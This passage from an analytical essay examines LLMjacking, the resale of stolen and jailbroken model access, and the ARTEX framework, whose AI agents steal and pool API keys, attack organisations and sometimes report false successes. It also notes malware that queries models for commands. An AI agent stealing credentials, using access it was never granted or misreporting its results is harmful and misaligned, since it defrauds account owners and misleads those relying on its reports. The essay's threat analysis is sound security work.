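The economics support the forecast, since a reseller can recover far more of a stolen account's value than a miner can. Prices have also become more specific. Help Net Security reports that Google found LLM Mixers charging between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for leading commercial models and for "jailbroken" ones, whose safety restrictions have been bypassed. The range is wide because models differ so much in price. The highest price isn't obviously a discount, since Claude 2 cost $24 per million output tokens in 2024.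 Some customers may be paying for anonymity or a jailbroken model instead of a lower price.

But Google has not published figures comparing LLMjacking with illegal cryptocurrency mining, so nobody outside the company can check whether criminals are switching from one to the other. Infor.pl presents an expectation as fact when it writes that LLMjacking is already displacing illegal mining. Miners are still active on the gateways that give access to paid models. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* that intruders were using such gateways to mine cryptocurrency.

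Those intruders may not have realised what they had, or may have preferred mining as a simpler business. A miner doesn't need to find customers, advertise or replace keys that stop working. An intruder can also mine on a server and sell the keys found on it. Google's forecast is therefore probably right for accounts that can run expensive models, but doubtful for the much larger number of ordinary servers.

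### What a stolen processor could not do

Much of the argument that AI differs in kind from the cloud also comes from Google's analysts, who stress how quickly losses mount. In one case, a botnet with leaked credentials made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before the owner cancelled the keys. A cryptocurrency miner on a hijacked server, by contrast, can use only that server's processor. However, thieves with cloud keys could already start new machines until they reached an account's limits, so the difference in speed is one of degree.

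A stronger argument is that stolen model access helps criminals attack other people. LB.ua points out that cheap access gives criminals a financial advantage over their victims, who need the same AI tools to defend themselves. In 聯合新聞網's *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起*, John Hultquist of Google says that attackers are using AI agents and stolen access to try to gain an advantage of scale over defenders. He adds that companies that protect their access also protect everyone else from large numbers of cheap, automated attacks. If he is right, companies may spend too little on this protection because they get only part of the benefit.

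Amazon has described a campaign in which attackers ran ARTEX, a free program that directs teams of AI agents, against AI gateways and other exposed AI applications for about a month from October 3, 2026. The agents stole API keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. TeamTNT's worms also used each hijacked machine to look for the next, but they followed steps that someone had written in advance, whereas a model accessed with stolen keys can choose the steps itself.

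Amazon learned of this because the agents tried to use its decoys as models. Their requests contained the campaign's working notes, including instructions to prefer companies' systems to personal projects and to grade each key by what it could reach. The requests are direct evidence that the agents were trying to run on other people's access, but weaker evidence of success. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that Amazon could not confirm every result in the notes and warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target they listed.

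Some attackers have put a language model inside their malware. TechRadar describes a backdoor that queried a model for commands to carry out its instructions, then ran them on the victim's system.

The last difference is that stolen model weights, unlike most stolen files, can do work for the thief, such as writing code or answering customers. Nobody can recall a copied file, so the thief can keep using the weights for as long as they have a machine to run them on. This difference is mostly theoretical so far, since no leading laboratory has confirmed losing its best model to a break-in.

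### Many decoys and few victims

The case for doubting both views is that the public evidence is thin. People who work with that evidence have raised some of its limits themselves. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that Amazon's account of the key thefts comes from decoys rather than from an investigation at a victim, and that little is known about the effect on victims.

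Amazon recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Those attempts rose roughly ninefold, while attempts on the other technologies Amazon monitors grew by about 80%. The growth figures are limited because they count attempts on decoys, and a single busy scanner can add a great many. Almost half of the AI exploits Amazon identified in 2026 targeted flaws published that year, so part of the rise may be due to attackers having more flaws to try.

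Amazon's figures on attack speed are more convincing, because one busy attacker can't distort a median so easily. In 2024, half of Amazon's new decoys received an attack on AI software within 19.5 hours. By 2026 the median was 107 minutes, about 11 times faster. The quickest attack came after 87 seconds.

Evidence from real victims is more solid, but there is little of it. Google's findings on LLMjacking come from what it calls "multiple" investigations by Mandiant. One subscription service that runs on stolen keys is enough to establish that the trade exists, but with such limited evidence, nobody can say how many companies have lost money or whether the typical loss is nearer $1,000 or $1 million.

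### Tools, access and data are separate markets

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three criminal markets as one: those for attack software, access to accounts and models, and stolen data. Evidence about one market is often presented as evidence about all three. For example, a rise in the price of stolen Claude accounts does not show whether anyone is buying malware.

Stolen access is the best-documented part of the trade. Investigators have found named services, published prices, sellers who guarantee replacements, and victims whose bills match the stolen use. They have also seen one group break in and another resell the access. The main gap is that nobody has published a reliable count of buyers or a reliable figure for a seller's income.

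The market in attack tools built for AI systems is much harder to find. As far as anyone knows, the ComfyUI scanner's author kept it private, and nobody has found an advertisement for ENCFORGE. Some products sold as attack tools only give buyers access to somebody else's model. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that sellers have passed off jailbroken public models as their own offensive tools, and gives the underground toolkit Xanthorox as an example.

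Data theft is common, but most of it has nothing to do with AI models. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that intruders targeted data in 73% of the cloud-related incidents that Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025. 28% of incidents showed signs of extortion, while in 45% the thieves had made no demand by the time Mandiant was involved. The report does not separate AI files from other data. TeamPCP sold credentials, and resellers allegedly sold transcripts of conversations with Claude, but there is no public record of anyone buying a stolen model.

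The comparison with the cloud works best for stolen access. It works less well for tools, because cloud attack kits such as AlienFox and Legion had sellers, tutorials and thousands of followers, while their AI equivalents are mostly private or free. It is too early to tell whether the comparison holds for stolen models.

### Free attack frameworks

ARTEX is the most prominent of the free tools. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The user gives ARTEX a goal in plain language. One AI agent divides the goal into tasks, and others run hacking tools and study the results. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user must connect it to one.

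On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven pentesting framework, since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and many other organisations. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

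Accounts differ on how many systems attackers entered in another attack in the alert, on customers of the IT company ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* refers to attempted sign-ins. If that is what the FBI meant, the attackers tried more than 2,250 systems and may have entered far fewer.

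Google published its own guidance on defending against these programs at the end of October, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). In November it reported that attackers, including ordinary criminals and suspected Chinese spies, were using at least four other open-source frameworks, and that one Chinese group was building its own. The programs find and exploit simple weaknesses and change tactics depending on how the target responds.

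IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left their databases open, which let the researchers see how the agents performed from the attacker's side. In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the operator set 292 goals and gave no further orders. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 per goal, and reported 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. Agents sometimes took a routine reply from a website as proof that they had stolen coins.

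In other campaigns the agents exploited real weaknesses and obtained databases and cloud credentials, so ARTEX can do damage. It seems to be better at breaking into systems than at making money. Amazon's account of the key thefts relies partly on what ARTEX agents wrote about their own work, so the false successes also bear on how reliable that account is.

Estimates of how widely ARTEX is used are based on counts of control panels rather than attacks. Censys found 1,465 machines with a panel open to the internet. About 650 were in two groups of identical machines, leaving some 815 that look like separate installations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. Roughly a tenth also ran other software that Censys classifies as a threat. Silas Cutler of Censys cautions in UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found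 online* that some of the panels may belong to authorised testers. Careful criminals would keep their panels hidden, so the number of malicious users could be higher or lower than the count.

### Do free tools shrink the market for paid ones?

Pirated copies of the cloud kits competed with the paid versions, which suggests that free attack tools can compete with paid ones. ARTEX started out free, so nobody had to pirate it.

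The developer of ARTEX took down the original code on October 8, after reports of abuse, and said that it was only for authorised testing. UA.News reports that the developers planned to supply later versions only to paying customers, and the FBI mentions a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. But Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, found several people still giving the program away. Other developers have also built on it. AntiFox, for example, began as a copy of an early version, and attackers use it to search hacked web servers for cloud credentials, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*.

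ARTEX PRO therefore has to compete with free copies of its own earlier code. It can still find buyers if its seller offers updates or support, as companies often do when they sell software that also has a free version. No one has published its sales, so how well this works is unknown. Sellers of basic scanners or password-guessing programs have a harder time, since ARTEX's agents can run free equivalents and fix their mistakes.

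Free frameworks could also increase the demand for stolen model access, because each one needs a model and may send it thousands of requests. So far this effect looks modest, because a legal account with a cheap provider was good enough for the people running the ten installations. Check Point found that large attacks cost only a few hundred dollars to run. Most of the installations used cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. One operator tried Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but switched to a more permissive Chinese model after getting refusals.

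The frameworks may have more effect on supply. Agents that search for keys around the clock put more of them on the market, which should lower prices unless demand also grows. Google reported in September that account prices had doubled, but ARTEX was then less than two months old, so the increase doesn't show which effect is larger. Free frameworks probably reduce what criminals pay for software and leave access as the most valuable thing to sell.

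### Safe defaults in the cloud and in AI software

Cloud providers were slow to adopt safe defaults, which protect people who never read the instructions. Amazon began blocking public access to new storage folders by default in April 2023, about six years after leaks from open folders became regular news.

Exposed control panels and similar interfaces accounted for 11.8% of the break-ins Google studied on its cloud in the first half of 2025 and 4.9% in the second. Google Cloud's report says safer defaults and better protection of credentials may be one reason attackers changed their methods.

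The figures support this less well than they seem to. Flaws in customers' software rose from 2.9% of break-ins to 44.5% over the same period, and growth on that scale shrinks every other share even if the number of incidents stays the same. Leaving software flaws out gives a fairer comparison of exposed interfaces with the remaining methods:

- First half: 11.8 ÷ 97.1 = 12.2%
- Second half: 4.9 ÷ 55.5 = 8.8%

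That is a fall of a little over a quarter, rather than more than half. On the same basis, the share for weak or missing passwords stayed at about 49%, and the share for other configuration mistakes rose from 30% to 38%. Safe defaults may have helped with exposed interfaces, but attackers still exploited many customers' mistakes.

Ray's developers responded faster than Amazon did with its storage service. They added a login about two years after researchers complained that Ray had none, and later versions turn it on by default. Other AI software has not made similar changes. Ollama still has no login of its own, and the ARTEX agents that Amazon observed were looking for AI applications with default administrator passwords or unfinished installations. The agents also looked for the Langflow flaw that JADEPUFFER used, about 18 months after CISA listed it as exploited by attackers.

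AI developers also have less control over their users than a cloud company. Amazon could change a setting on its own systems and protect every new storage folder from that day. Ray's developers can only publish a new version and hope that people install it. Many AI tools run on machines that a single employee set up for an experiment, and the company's security staff may not know that the machines exist. Amazon now advises companies to list their model servers and MCP servers along with their other important systems, and to require a login before connecting them to the internet. Adding the login the next day is too late, because attacks on new decoys typically arrive in under two hours.
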